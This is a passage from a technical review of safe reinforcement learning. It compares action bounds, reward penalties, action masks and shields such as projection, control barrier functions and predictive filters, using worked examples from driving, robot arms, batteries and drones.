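De Cooman and colleagues conclude that the bounded policies never crashed during training. Their graphs show only evaluation episodes, which have no exploration noise, but the conclusion is plausible because the noise could not push an action outside the bounds. A single set of 50 crash-free episodes would rule out only crash rates above about 6% per episode, at 95% confidence. The repeated evaluations make a rate that high unlikely, although De Cooman and colleagues don't report how many they ran.

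### One set of penalties

The paper describes only one reward for the highway, so the bounded policies were apparently trained with the same penalties as the third policy. The experiment therefore shows what bounds add to a reward that already includes penalties, and the result depends on how well De Cooman and colleagues chose those penalties. They don't report the penalty weights or any attempt to vary them.

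The size of the crash penalty is especially important here because every term in the reward is a penalty and a crash ends the episode, which stops the other penalties. Suppose the car loses an average of 0.2 points per step for driving too slowly or off-centre. With γ = 0.99, driving on indefinitely has a return of −20. If the crash penalty were less than 20, crashing immediately would give a higher return. The paper gives neither the crash penalty nor the discount factor for the highway, so readers can't check whether the penalty was large enough.

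*Optimal Planning of Hybrid Energy Storage Systems using Curtailed Renewable Energy* (2022) shows how much the penalty weight can matter. The study penalized a learner for trying to charge or discharge a battery by more than was possible. The learner's requests were too large at low weights, and it became too passive at high ones. Average reward rose with the weight and then fell, so the researchers chose a weight between the extremes. An experiment that tests only one weight could therefore use a good one or a poor one.

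The bounded highway policies also had more information. The braking formula gave them a maximum safe speed, while the third policy had to learn this from experience. Its penalty for following too closely depended only on distance. In the earlier example, a car 40 metres behind a leader travelling at 20 metres per second should not exceed 26.5 metres per second. If the distance penalty began at 20 metres, the car could drive at 30 metres per second at that distance without being penalised. A fairer test would penalise the car for exceeding the braking formula's limit, so that the comparison would isolate the benefit of enforcing that limit.

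De Cooman and colleagues did not test a shield either. A shield based on the same formula might also have prevented every crash, so the experiment can't show that bounds are the best way to enforce the limit. Other researchers can't easily repeat it, because the simulator is proprietary. Ford funded the work, and the team has filed a patent application for this use of the bounds.

### The pendulum and the lunar lander

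In two smaller tests, De Cooman and colleagues compared bounded SAC policies with an ordinary SAC policy, again using ten seeds. They mention no extra safety penalties for the ordinary policy, so these tests measure the effect of adding bounds to a standard task.

On the pendulum, the bounds that help with balancing gave higher returns early in training but did not make the policies converge sooner. Every policy solved the task within 50,000 steps, or 250 episodes. De Cooman and colleagues explain that the bounded policies needed extra time to learn how the changing limits affected their outputs. In such an easy task, this extra time cancelled out the early advantage.

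The second set of pendulum bounds, which discourages use of the right-hand side, slightly lowered the final return. The quickest way up from some starting positions is on the right, so the bounded policy took longer from those positions. The ordinary policy used both sides about equally, while the bounded policy, as intended, used the right side only to leave starting positions there and to build up speed near the bottom.

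As well as the main engine, the lunar lander's bounds restrict its two side engines, which share one command. This command fires the left engine above 0.5, the right engine below −0.5, and neither in between. The limits on this command appear to be:

| Situation | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted left and not rotating back fast enough | 0.51 | 1 |
| Tilted right and not rotating back fast enough | −1 | −0.51 |
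| Otherwise | −1 | 1 |

The paper prints the last upper limit as −1, almost certainly a misprint. With both limits at −1, the right engine would fire at full power whenever the craft was level. When the craft tilted left, the lower limit of 0.51 would be above the upper limit. The environment's documentation, Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, gives the full range of each command as −1 to 1. For anyone repeating the test, the paper's code, available from the GitHub account dcbr, is a better source for the limits than the printed formula.

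With the bounds, significantly fewer landings ended in a crash or too far from the landing zone, although some still did. All the bounded policies performed better than the ordinary policy early in training. The policy with hyperbolic rescaling lost this advantage, but the others also converged sooner than the ordinary policy.

The hyperbolic function's poor result may be due more to its anchor than to the shape of its curve. No single anchor fits the side engines' limits, because the two ranges, 0.51 to 1 and −1 to −0.51, don't overlap. With an anchor of 0 and limits of 0.51 and 1, the hyperbolic formula would turn an output of 0.3 into about −8.3. The piecewise linear formula would leave an output of 0.2 unchanged, which keeps the side engine off when the bounds should force it on. The paper doesn't report which anchors these tests used or how the program handled the conflict.

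### Robot arms

Kiemel and Kröger compared their joint bounds with two kinds of penalty on a simulated seven-joint arm. The task was to keep all the joints moving as fast as possible for five seconds without exceeding their position or velocity limits. This is a hard test for a penalty because the robot earns reward for working close to those limits.

With the "hard" penalty, the reward fell to zero whenever a joint exceeded a limit. The "soft" penalty reduced the reward gradually once a joint passed 50% of its maximum position or velocity. Kiemel and Kröger trained each policy with PPO until it converged, then ran it 1,000 times. In their results, a velocity or position of 1 is the limit:

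| Decisions per second | Method | Average velocity | Runs with a violation | Highest position | Highest velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Bounds | 0.91 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 240 | Soft penalty | 0.51 | 8.0% | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| 240 | Hard penalty | 0.71 | 52.7% | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| 20 | Bounds | 0.88 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | Soft penalty | 0.44 | 1.2% | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| 20 | Hard penalty | 0.58 | 41.5% | 1.14 | 1.69 |

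The bounded policies were faster and safer, and came close to the best possible average velocity of about 0.92. Unlike in the highway experiment, the penalties used the same position and velocity limits as the bounds. The bounds still had an advantage because their formula also gives how early a joint must start to slow down.

Both penalties were fairly weak baselines. The hard penalty never made the reward negative, so a robot that violated a limit lost only the reward for the steps in which the violation happened. At 240 decisions per second, a five-second run has 1,200 steps, so exceeding a limit for 10 of them loses less than 1% of the reward. A policy might gain more than that by exceeding the limit. With the soft penalty, the robot was rewarded for going fast but penalized from half speed upward, and the resulting policies averaged about half speed. Kiemel and Kröger describe this as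 distorting the goal of the task. A steep penalty that began just below the limit might have done better, but they did not report testing one.

### Batteries and buildings

A battery's action bounds change with its charge, since a full battery can't charge and an empty one can't discharge. Jeong, Ku and Park (2024), in *Time-Varying Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Control*, trained a PPO agent to buy electricity when it was cheap and sell it when it was expensive. They compared three ways of handling actions outside the feasible range.

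The first method only cut off the impossible part of a request. The resulting policy sold the energy it started with and then did nothing, earning an average of $4.78 per half-hour. The second method also subtracted a penalty from the reward and earned $11.51. The third put the same penalty formula directly into the network's training objective and earned $14.88, 29% more than the second.

If m is the network's average action and l and u are the current limits, the formula is

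min(m − l, 0)² + min(u − m, 0)²

The penalty is zero inside the limits and grows with the square of the distance outside them. In this study, negative actions charge the battery, so the limits for a full battery are 0 and 1, and an output of −0.3 gives a penalty of 0.09. If the penalty is part of the reward, the learner has to try different actions to learn that it should increase its output, whereas the slope of a penalty in the training objective gives that direction immediately.

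This comparison controls for knowledge better than the highway study does, because both methods use the same limits and the same formula. It suggests that both the constraint and the way a learner receives it matter. But the third method doesn't enforce a hard bound, since the network's output can still leave the range. The test also covered only one battery and about ten days of prices, and Jeong and colleagues don't report repeated training runs or a range of penalty weights.

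Grams also included penalties in the obstacle-avoidance tests, but they were not among the leading methods when the obstacles were present during training.

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning control, reports that learning agents rarely replace a building's existing controls completely. A layer that enforces limits usually remains between the agent and the equipment. Moving a constraint into the reward changes what the agent learns but does not remove this layer. Engineers in this field are therefore more likely to combine penalties with hard limits than to rely on penalties alone.

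### Masks for discrete actions

Researchers have compared constraints with penalties more thoroughly for discrete actions than for continuous ones. The discrete counterpart of an action bound is a mask, which removes some options before the policy chooses. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) tested masks in a simple strategy game in which a PPO agent had to collect resources. Each turn, the agent chose a square of the map and gave an order to the unit there. Usually only two squares held a unit it could command, so a random choice of square was valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 × 4 map and 0.35% of the time on a 24 × 24 map.

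Huang and Ontañón compared a mask on the choice of squares with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each invalid action, using four seeds and four map sizes. With the mask, the agent reached a return of 40 on every map. It also reached 40 on the smallest map with a penalty of 0.01, but on the three larger maps none of the penalties gave an average return above 1. With a penalty of 1 on the smallest map, the agent learned to avoid invalid squares but didn't learn the task, and its return was 0.

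Unlike the continuous experiments with bounds, this study varied the size of the penalty. However, an invalid order in the game has no effect, whereas an unsafe action can cause damage. Valid choices were also extremely rare on the larger maps. A car can usually choose from a wide range of safe speeds, so removing the unsafe ones would help less. The gain could be larger when an action has many components. If half of each joint's range is safe on a seven-joint arm, a random command is safe for all the joints less than 1% of the time.

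*Confessions of a Masked MDP*, from October 2026, gives a theoretical argument against using penalties to learn which actions are valid. If an action's validity in a given state never varies, one attempt is enough to determine it. A penalty mixes this certain information with a noisy reward, so the learner may need many attempts to separate them. In the paper's model, each attempt reveals an exact score that depends linearly on d known features. A sensible learner then makes at most d mistakes before it can identify every invalid action.

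The paper's experiments don't test this argument, because they compare two ways of learning a mask and don't include a penalty method. The argument also applies poorly to crashes. A risky overtaking manoeuvre may succeed 99 times in 100, so one success doesn't prove it is safe, and a hard constraint doesn't allow even d mistakes.

### How training suppresses valid actions

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies one way learning without a mask can go wrong. In the game Craftax, the action "descend" works only on a staircase. Everywhere else it achieves nothing, so training makes it less likely. But the network uses many of the same weights for corridors and staircases, so "descend" also becomes less likely on staircases the agent has not yet reached.

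The policy scores each action, then converts the scores to probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the sum. Suppose the network represents corridors and staircases so similarly that lowering the score for "descend" by 1 in a corridor also lowers it by 0.8 on a staircase. Lowering the corridor score by 5 then lowers the staircase score by 4. If all 43 actions on the staircase start with equal scores and the other 42 scores stay the same, the probability of descending there drops from 2.3% to about 0.04%.

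Zabounidis and colleagues prove that the probability is at most

e⁻ᴷ/n

where n is the number of actions and K is the total suppression built up before the agent first reaches the staircase. The proof assumes that the action is always worse than some valid alternative in the states visited so far, and that the network's features for those states overlap with its features for the new one. Each update is proportional to how much worse the action is than the policy's average. The effect therefore occurs even without an explicit penalty, and adding one makes it stronger.

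An entropy bonus keeps the probability above zero, but the guaranteed minimum can be tiny. It is exp(−r_max/(β(1 − γ))), where r_max is the largest reward, β is the weight of the bonus and γ is the discount factor. With r_max = 1, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the minimum is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which offers no practical protection.

In the Craftax experiments without a mask, the probability of descending on a staircase fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, it was about 50% or higher. The final scores were much closer. The largest network scored 45.6 with a mask and 43.9 without one, and in a simpler version of the game it scored 18.9 with a mask and 19.2 without. In these games, suppression mainly delayed learning. The experiments compared masks with leaving every action available, and did not vary the size of a penalty.

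A drawback of masks is that agents trained with them can perform worse when the mask is removed. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask after training, the score in Craftax fell to −0.9. Huang and Ontañón's agents still earned returns between 17 and 34 out of 40 without the mask, but these were lower than with it. A policy with rescaled action bounds depends on the bounds even more directly, because the current limits determine which action each output produces. The program that computes the bounds must therefore keep running after training.

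### Suppression with continuous actions

Zabounidis and colleagues tested only discrete actions and note that continuous ones may behave differently. A Gaussian policy has a centre and a width rather than a separate score for each action, so a penalty that discourages one action also shifts the probabilities of all the others.

An effect similar to suppression could still occur. Suppose a car learns in heavy traffic that high speeds bring penalties, and shared weights also lower the mean of its speed distribution on an empty road from 25 to 20 metres per second. With a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, the probability density at 28 metres per second falls by a factor of about 970. The car would then almost never try that speed, even though it is safe and useful on the empty road.

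Recovery should be easier than in Craftax, because neighbouring speeds give the learner useful information. If 22 metres per second earns more reward than 20, the policy shifts towards higher speeds, and it can keep doing so until it reaches 28. A discrete agent gets no such information about "descend" from trying other actions. The continuous learner would have more trouble if the good action lay beyond a range of bad ones, as when a vehicle must steer sharply to avoid an obstacle and would hit it if it turned only slightly.

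Action bounds remove the cause of this effect, because the policy never tries the unsafe speeds and so never learns to avoid them. They don't prevent other interference between states. For example, a bounded policy that learns to choose low outputs in traffic may also choose them on an empty road.

The continuous experiments don't settle whether suppression happens in practice. Jeong and colleagues' penalised policy used its battery less, which they attribute to caution about charging it fully or emptying it. Suppression could produce such caution, but so could too large a penalty. To distinguish these two explanations, researchers could train a car only in traffic, with several penalty sizes, and record how likely it is to choose high speeds on an empty road before it has driven on one.

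## Shields that replace or project unsafe actions

A reward penalty changes how a policy learns, so it can't help when a trained policy still occasionally proposes an unsafe action. A shield can help because it sits between the policy and the machine and doesn't need to alter the policy.

### Before the choice or after it

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct. A program computes the shield from a safety rule and a rough model of how the system can respond to each action. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, never or at the next step.

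One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while a valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The learner's task is to save energy. The program treats the problem as a game in which the shield sets the valve and an opponent picks any flows the model allows. The shield permits an action only if it can still obey every rule afterwards, whatever the opponent does. For example, it never opens the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres, and the level must stay below 100.

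A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, while a *post-posed* shield checks the action the learner has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe. The learner can also submit a ranked list of actions, in which case the post-posed shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

Action bounds are the continuous version of a preemptive shield, with an interval or another set instead of a list of allowed actions. The relevant contrast is therefore between bounds and post-posed shields, and from here on "shield" means only the post-posed kind.

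Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields of both kinds on two grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari game and the water tank. The shielded agents obeyed the safety rules and performed at least as well as the unshielded ones, and in the tank task they found the best policy considerably sooner. The car had to drive around a block by choosing among eight headings. It never crashed with a shield but was still crashing at the end of training without one. The car's shield took two seconds to compute, and its only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall.

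This construction requires a system with a small number of discrete states. Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation needed to build such a shield grows exponentially with the number of states. Dividing each joint position of a seven-joint arm into 100 steps gives 10¹⁴ states, so shields for continuous systems usually rely on other kinds of checks.

### Replacing an unsafe action

With φ(s, a) as the safety check, action replacement executes

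a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise

The replacement ψ(s) is either a random action from the verified safe set or the command of a backup controller. If the toy drone is 0.8 metres above its hover point, where safe moves range from −0.5 to 0.1 metres, the policy might output a climb of 0.3 metres. A random safe move descends by 0.2 metres on average, and a backup controller that returns the drone to its hover point as fast as possible descends by 0.5 metres. Both replacements are safe, but neither resembles the policy's action.

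Krasowski and colleagues' survey includes methods that choose the replacement action more carefully. One tests several random actions near the proposed one, executes the nearest that passes, and uses the backup controller if none does. Another takes over at the edge of the safe region and steers away from danger as strongly as possible. Its developers argue that on real machines with uncertain models, this works better than making the smallest correction.

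### The nearest safe action

Action projection makes that smallest correction. It solves

minimise ‖a′ − a‖ subject to φ(s, a′) = 1

When an action has one component and the safe actions form an interval, projection is the same as clipping. For the drone, both change a move of 0.3 to 0.1, the nearest safe move.

When an action has several components, projection can preserve more of it than rescaling does. If the quadrotor's two thrusts may differ by at most 0.05 and the policy outputs (0.9, 0.5), projection gives the nearest safe action, (0.725, 0.675), which keeps the total thrust at 1.4. The ray mask, which shrinks the action's distance from the centre of the safe set, would give (0.54, 0.5) and cut the total to 1.04.

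But projection tends to leave the system close to its limits. If the drone climbs by the permitted 0.1 metres and the wind lifts it by another 0.1, it reaches 1 metre and must then descend by at least 0.1. Krasowski and colleagues found that a few unsafe proposals in a row could shrink the safe set to almost nothing. Small numerical errors could then leave the optimiser without a solution, so a projection shield also needs a fallback, such as a backup controller or the rest of an earlier plan.

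Projection also requires a safety condition that an optimiser can handle. These conditions most commonly come from control barrier functions and predictive models.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h(s) measures how far a state is from the edge of the safe region. It is positive inside, zero on the edge and negative outside. For a system whose state changes at the rate m(s) + b(s)a, the action must satisfy

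∇h(s) · (m(s) + b(s)a) ≥ −α(h(s))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero at zero and increases with h, so the margin can shrink quickly when it is large but can't shrink at all once it reaches zero. (Krasowski and colleagues print the condition without the minus sign, which would require the margin to grow even when the system is well inside the safe region.)

For the car behind a stalled lorry, h could be the distance left between them after full braking. With α(h) = 0.5h, h may shrink by at most 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres, and by at most 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres.

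The condition is linear in the action, so finding the nearest permitted action is a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem that standard solvers handle quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed this approach for cars in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*.

Zhao and colleagues give a version for controllers that act in discrete steps, which amounts to

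h(s′) ≥ (1 − η)h(s)

where η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the margin one step may use up. For the toy drone's upper limit, h is 1 minus the height. At a height of 0.8 metres, η = 1 permits a climb of 0.1, the same as the bound from the invariant set, while η = 0.5 permits no climb at all. At the hover point, η = 0.5 limits a climb to 0.4 metres, although the full 0.5 would be safe.

A barrier function therefore makes the shield intervene earlier and more gently than only checking whether the next state is inside an invariant set. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) builds the barrier function from an invariant set's gauge, the measure used in Tabas and Zhang's gauge map. One parameter sets how early the shield intervenes. The paper also offers a faster learned approximation, but its guarantee covers only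 the exact calculation.

Finding a valid barrier function is difficult, particularly among moving obstacles, and a poor one can require more than the machine can do. Suppose a rule lets the gap between a car and a stationary lorry shrink each second by at most half the gap's current length. At a gap of 50 metres, a car travelling at 25 metres per second just satisfies the rule. To keep satisfying it, the car must brake at 12.5 metres per second squared, but its brakes can deliver only 5. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) addresses such conflicts between safety conditions and actuator limits. For linear systems, it derives tests that certify in advance that every state in a region has a permitted action.

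### Predictive filters

A predictive filter checks an action by looking for a safe way to continue after it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have an optimiser search for a plan of N actions that meets these conditions:

- the first action is as close as possible to the policy's proposal;
- every predicted state and action stays within its limits;
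- the plan ends in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the system safe from then on.

The machine executes only the first action, and the filter plans again at the next step. If the optimiser finds no full-length plan, the filter shortens the horizon so that the rest of the previous plan is still a solution. If necessary, the filter follows the previous plan into the terminal set, where the known controller takes over.

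For the car, the terminal set could be every state in which it has stopped short of the lorry. With a gap of 50 metres and braking of 5 metres per second squared, a five-step plan permits the full 17.9 metres per second. A three-step plan permits only 10 metres per second, because one second at the chosen speed leaves only two seconds for braking. Longer plans exclude fewer safe actions but take more computation.

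The filter never computes the safe set, which makes it attractive for systems with complicated dynamics, but it does need a model. When the model is uncertain, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits along the plan so that the real system stays safe with a chosen probability. They tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up without overshooting, starting with data mostly from near the bottom. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warn that even minor deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem with softened limits, which always has a solution and guides the system back to states where the original filter works.

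Moving obstacles can make a state that is safe to end in now unsafe later. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to include moving obstacles in the predictive approach and still prove lasting safety.

### A correction in one formula

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal and colleagues avoid running an optimiser at all. They assume that the machine reports a safety signal c, such as a temperature, that must stay below a limit C. A small neural network takes the state and produces a vector g(s), which estimates how much each action component will change the signal in the next step:

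c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

The network can be complicated in the state, but the prediction is linear in the action. The actions within the limit therefore lie on one side of a flat boundary, c(s) + g · a = C. If the policy's action μ is on the wrong side, the shortest way back is at right angles to the boundary, which is the direction of g. The corrected action must then have the form

a* = μ − λg

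Substituting this into the boundary equation gives

λ = (c(s) + g · μ − C) / (g · g)

If the result is negative, μ is already safe and λ becomes zero.

For example, a server room is at 25 °C and has a limit of 27 °C. Two controls each turn down one cooling unit, and g = (3, 4), so turning the first unit down by a full step warms the room by 3 degrees and the second by 4. The policy proposes (0.6, 0.5), which gives a predicted temperature of 25 + 1.8 + 2 = 28.8 °C, 1.8 degrees over the limit. Then λ = 1.8 / (g · g) = 1.8 / 25 = 0.072, and the corrected action is (0.6 − 0.216, 0.5 − 0.288) = (0.384, 0.212), which brings the prediction to exactly 27 °C. The second control changes more because it affects the temperature more.

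A limit is active when the nearest safe action lies on its boundary. With several signals, the formula works only if at most one limit is active. Dalal and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for an agent avoiding obstacles, which is usually closest to one obstacle at a time.

The rule for choosing which limit to correct can fail even when the assumption of a single active limit holds. It computes λ for every limit and applies the correction with the largest λ. Suppose the policy proposes a = 1, and the two limits are 2a ≤ 0 and 0.5a ≤ 0.2. The values of λ are 0.5 and 1.2, so the rule corrects for the second limit. This gives 0.4, which violates the first limit. The right answer is 0, where only the first limit is active. Multiplying each λ by the length of its sensitivity vector g before comparing them fixes the problem. The flaw may not have affected the paper's tests, where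 every signal was a distance to a wall and the sensitivities were probably similar.

Even when the policy's proposal breaks only one limit, correcting it can break another. Suppose the server room may use at most 83 kilowatts and uses 90 − 10a₁ − 10a₂. The original proposal uses 79, but the corrected action runs the cooling harder and uses about 84. The nearest action that satisfies both limits is (0.8, −0.1), which turns the first unit down further and the second slightly up.

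*Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (Goel, 2026) gives a quick test for such cases. A program corrects the action for all the violated limits together, then checks that every other limit still holds and that no multiplier λ is negative. If both conditions hold, the result is exactly the nearest safe action. Otherwise, the program can try every combination of limits that might be active. With two action components and ten limits there are at most 56 combinations, but with seven components and twenty limits there are about 138,000.

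### The tests of the safety layer

Dalal and colleagues tested their formula, which they call a safety layer, with DDPG on four simulated tasks. In two of them, the policy set the velocity of a ball that had to follow a moving target along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it fired the thrusters of a spaceship that had to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. An episode ended if the ball left its region or the ship touched a wall. To leave room for inertia, the layer started correcting the ball 0.1 units from each boundary of its one-unit-wide region, and the ship 0.05 units from each wall.

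The experiments compared the layer with plain DDPG and with a reward penalty for going near a boundary. The penalty results use the best of six margins between 0.08 and 0.23 for each task. Each method had ten training runs per task.

No evaluation episode in any run ended in a violation with the safety layer, whereas a significant share did with the penalty, regardless of the margin. The layer also gave the highest returns and the fastest learning on the ball tasks, and was the only method that learned the spaceship tasks. Without it, the ship kept hitting walls before it found the target, its only source of reward.

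The researchers varied the margin but reported only one penalty size per task, so the penalty could have performed better at another size. In the spaceship tasks it was 1,000, the same as the reward for reaching the target, so a single step too close to a wall could cancel out a success. This may be why the ship earned lower returns with the penalty than with plain DDPG.

The researchers also trained the layer's g beforehand on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Those episodes ended when the agent broke a limit, so the record of zero violations doesn't cover the data collection. On a real machine, the researchers expect a cautious backup controller to take over before any harm occurs.

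A learned model also weakens the guarantee. If turning down the second cooling unit warms the room by 5 degrees per step instead of the predicted 4, the corrected action leads to 27.2 degrees. Projection puts the action exactly on the predicted limit, so any underestimate of the warming causes a violation unless there is some slack. Zhao and colleagues object that most real systems are not linear in the way the formula requires, and Krasowski and colleagues class the method as probabilistic, not provably safe. Low prediction error doesn't ensure safety either. When Dalal and colleagues collected data by holding one random action for a whole episode, the network predicted more accurately but the layer protected the agent less well.

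Predicting only one step ahead is another weakness, because the slack has to cover the whole stopping distance. A spaceship moving twice as fast needs four times as much slack.

### Making interventions rarer

Even a sound shield can make a robot unpleasant to work with if it keeps stopping the robot abruptly. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) starts from a shield that always has a verified emergency stop ready. Each policy action lasts for several control steps. At every control step, the shield checks one more step of the intended motion followed by a full stop, allowing for every movement that people or obstacles could make. If a collision is possible, the robot carries out the last stop that passed the check.

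This keeps the robot safe, but the stop can come in the middle of an action. Thumm and colleagues therefore add a check at the start of each action that covers both the whole action and the stop. If the check fails, *proactive replacement* tries random actions until one passes, while *proactive projection* searches for a reachable position near the intended one. If neither method finds a safe action, the robot takes a neutral action, such as not moving. The original shield remains active throughout.

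They compared these methods with a constrained learner that also had the shield and treated each intervention as a cost. The first tests used four navigation tasks from Safety Gym, with ten training runs per method. The shield prevented every collision. Proactive projection greatly reduced interventions with a slight loss of return, and it had a higher return than the constrained learner. Proactive replacement helped less because its random search often found no action that passed.

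Two of the tasks also penalised the robot for touching the wrong button. The shield couldn't prevent this, because the correct button can change while the robot is standing on it, which puts even a stationary robot in violation. The constrained learner reduced these errors significantly, so Thumm and colleagues recommend constrained learning for limits that aren't critical to safety.

In the second test, a simulated six-joint arm had to reach a target close to a moving person. With the shield alone, the robot needed an emergency stop in 2.5% of steps, or about ten times in a full 400-step episode. Both proactive methods reduced this to around 0.25%, or about once per episode. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it slightly. The constrained learner never found a policy that did the task well with few interventions, even after extensive tuning. The team also ran the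 trained policies on a real arm and reported smoother movements, but gave no measurements.

A simpler remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each intervention. In one of the navigation tasks, a penalty of 0.01 made no difference, while a penalty of 0.1 made the agent avoid interventions but perform worse on the task.

### Learned filters and real robots

Recent shields for robots with many joints often replace the proof of safety with a learned estimate or a detailed simulation. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) puts the practical limit for computing safe sets by dynamic programming at six continuous state variables, but its Safety Gymnasium tasks have more than 40 observed variables. In those tasks, a neural filter significantly reduced violations, and a filter that simulated the consequences of each action eliminated them.

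*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) combines projection with replacement. A learned critic predicts whether an action is safe, and the filter takes a fixed number of gradient steps to look for the nearest action the critic rates as safe. If it finds none, a learned fallback policy takes over.

*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) adds a predictive filter to a four-legged robot with 12 joints. The filter changes where the feet should land and leaves the joint commands to the existing policy. It simulates five footsteps ahead and, if it predicts a collision, tests hundreds of alternatives on a graphics card. Because this is slow, the filter plans only three times a second, while the policy runs 50 times a second. In simulated clutter, the robot still touched obstacles in about 30 time steps per episode, fewer than with no filter or with a barrier function or reachability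 method that simplified the robot to a wheeled vehicle. The filter penalizes collisions heavily instead of imposing a hard constraint, and the feet don't always land where it plans. The team also ran it on the real robot.

Shields for robot arms that learn from demonstrations leave even more violations. *CarryOn* (2026) added geometric checks to an existing policy on a benchmark of tabletop tasks. The share of episodes with a violation fell from 71.1% to 22.7%, and the share in which the robot finished the task without a violation rose from 6.7% to 14.6%. The robot still didn't finish the task in most of the violation-free episodes with the shield.

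*FAITH* (2026) trains a 29-joint humanoid with a learned filter. When the filter predicts that no action is safe, it approximates the least harmful one. In a hardware test, the robot regained its balance after a light push without touching nearby boxes. The paper describes this as a qualitative demonstration and gives no safety statistics or formal guarantee. Hardware results so far show that shields can run on complex robots, but provide little evidence of how often they fail.

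### Checking one action or describing all of them

Shields and bounds need similar knowledge but use it in different ways:

| Method | Calculation at each step | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Backup controller | One check, plus a backup command if it fails | A yes-or-no test and a safe fallback |
| Random search | One check per candidate | A yes-or-no test and a fallback |
| Projection | One optimisation, or a formula in simple cases | Safety conditions that an optimiser can use |
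| Action bounds | The limits of a whole set of safe actions | A formula for the limits, or an optimisation over sets |

Checking an action requires using the model to predict its consequences. Setting bounds requires working backwards from acceptable consequences to all the actions that lead to them. For the braking rule, this takes one square root. For a walking robot whose feet keep making and breaking contact with the ground, there may be no practical way to do it, even though a simulator can predict the consequences of each action.

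Zhao and colleagues describe a shield that needs only a simulator and a function that scores how dangerous a state is. It simulates the proposed action for one step and, if the result is unsafe, searches outwards in several directions for a safe alternative. Computing action bounds with such a simulator would take far more runs. Testing every combination of ten values for each of seven joints requires ten million simulations per decision, and still wouldn't show whether the values in between are safe. Testing only the ends of an interval isn't enough either. If an obstacle blocks steering angles from −30 to 20 degrees, −90 and 90 degrees both pass the test, but some angles between them cause a collision.

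When a shield uses a backup controller, the computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of possible actions. Krasowski and colleagues call this the only feasible kind of replacement when a complex system has too little time to compute its safe set before deciding. The shield can work even if the only action known in advance to be safe is an emergency stop. Bounds containing only that action would leave the policy no choice, but a shield also allows any other action that passes its check.

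A shield is also the practical choice for a trained policy that is impractical to retrain. Adding rescaled bounds to such a policy would change the meaning of its outputs, including the safe ones, whereas a shield leaves safe actions unchanged. *CarryOn* and *Shield-Loco* both use shields to protect policies that were already trained.

Where a formula for the limits exists, bounds can need less computation than shields. Kiemel and Kröger's formula for joint limits takes far less computation than a filter that must simulate hundreds of possible futures. Their follow-up work uses each method where it needs little computation, with bounds for joint limits and checks for collisions and torques.

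## What the agent learns when a shield corrects it

Even when action bounds and a shield enforce the same safe interval, they can give the learner very different data. A shield can map many outputs to the same action, which makes it harder to learn which outputs to change.

### One safe interval, different actions

Suppose a policy draws its action from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the safe actions in the current state run from −1 to 0.5. About 73% of the draws lie above 0.5. A projection shield changes each of these to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged.

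Linear rescaling treats the same draw as a normalised action ã between −1 and 1, and maps it to −0.25 + 0.75ã. An output of 0.8 becomes 0.35, and the full range of outputs is spread over the interval from −1 to 0.5. If the program truncates the probability distribution at −1 and 1 before drawing ã, as De Cooman and colleagues do, no actions pile up at the limit.

| Method | Share of actions at exactly 0.5 | Average action |
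|---|---|---|
| Projection | 73% | 0.42 |
| Linear rescaling of a truncated curve | 0% | 0.14 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | 0% | −0.13 |

Krasowski and colleagues point out that projection makes a policy try actions at the edge of the safe set far more often than actions inside it. Random replacement makes every safe action more likely by the same amount, so the policy explores more but makes less use of what it has learned. Extra attempts at the edge can be useful, for example when a car should drive as fast as is safe, but they are mostly wasted when the best action is well inside the interval.

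### Many proposals, one result

Action aliasing occurs when a shield maps many unsafe actions to one safe action. When the toy drone is at 0.8 metres, the highest safe climb is 0.1 metres, so a projection shield changes proposed climbs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 metres to 0.1 metres. All three proposals then lead to the same next state and reward.

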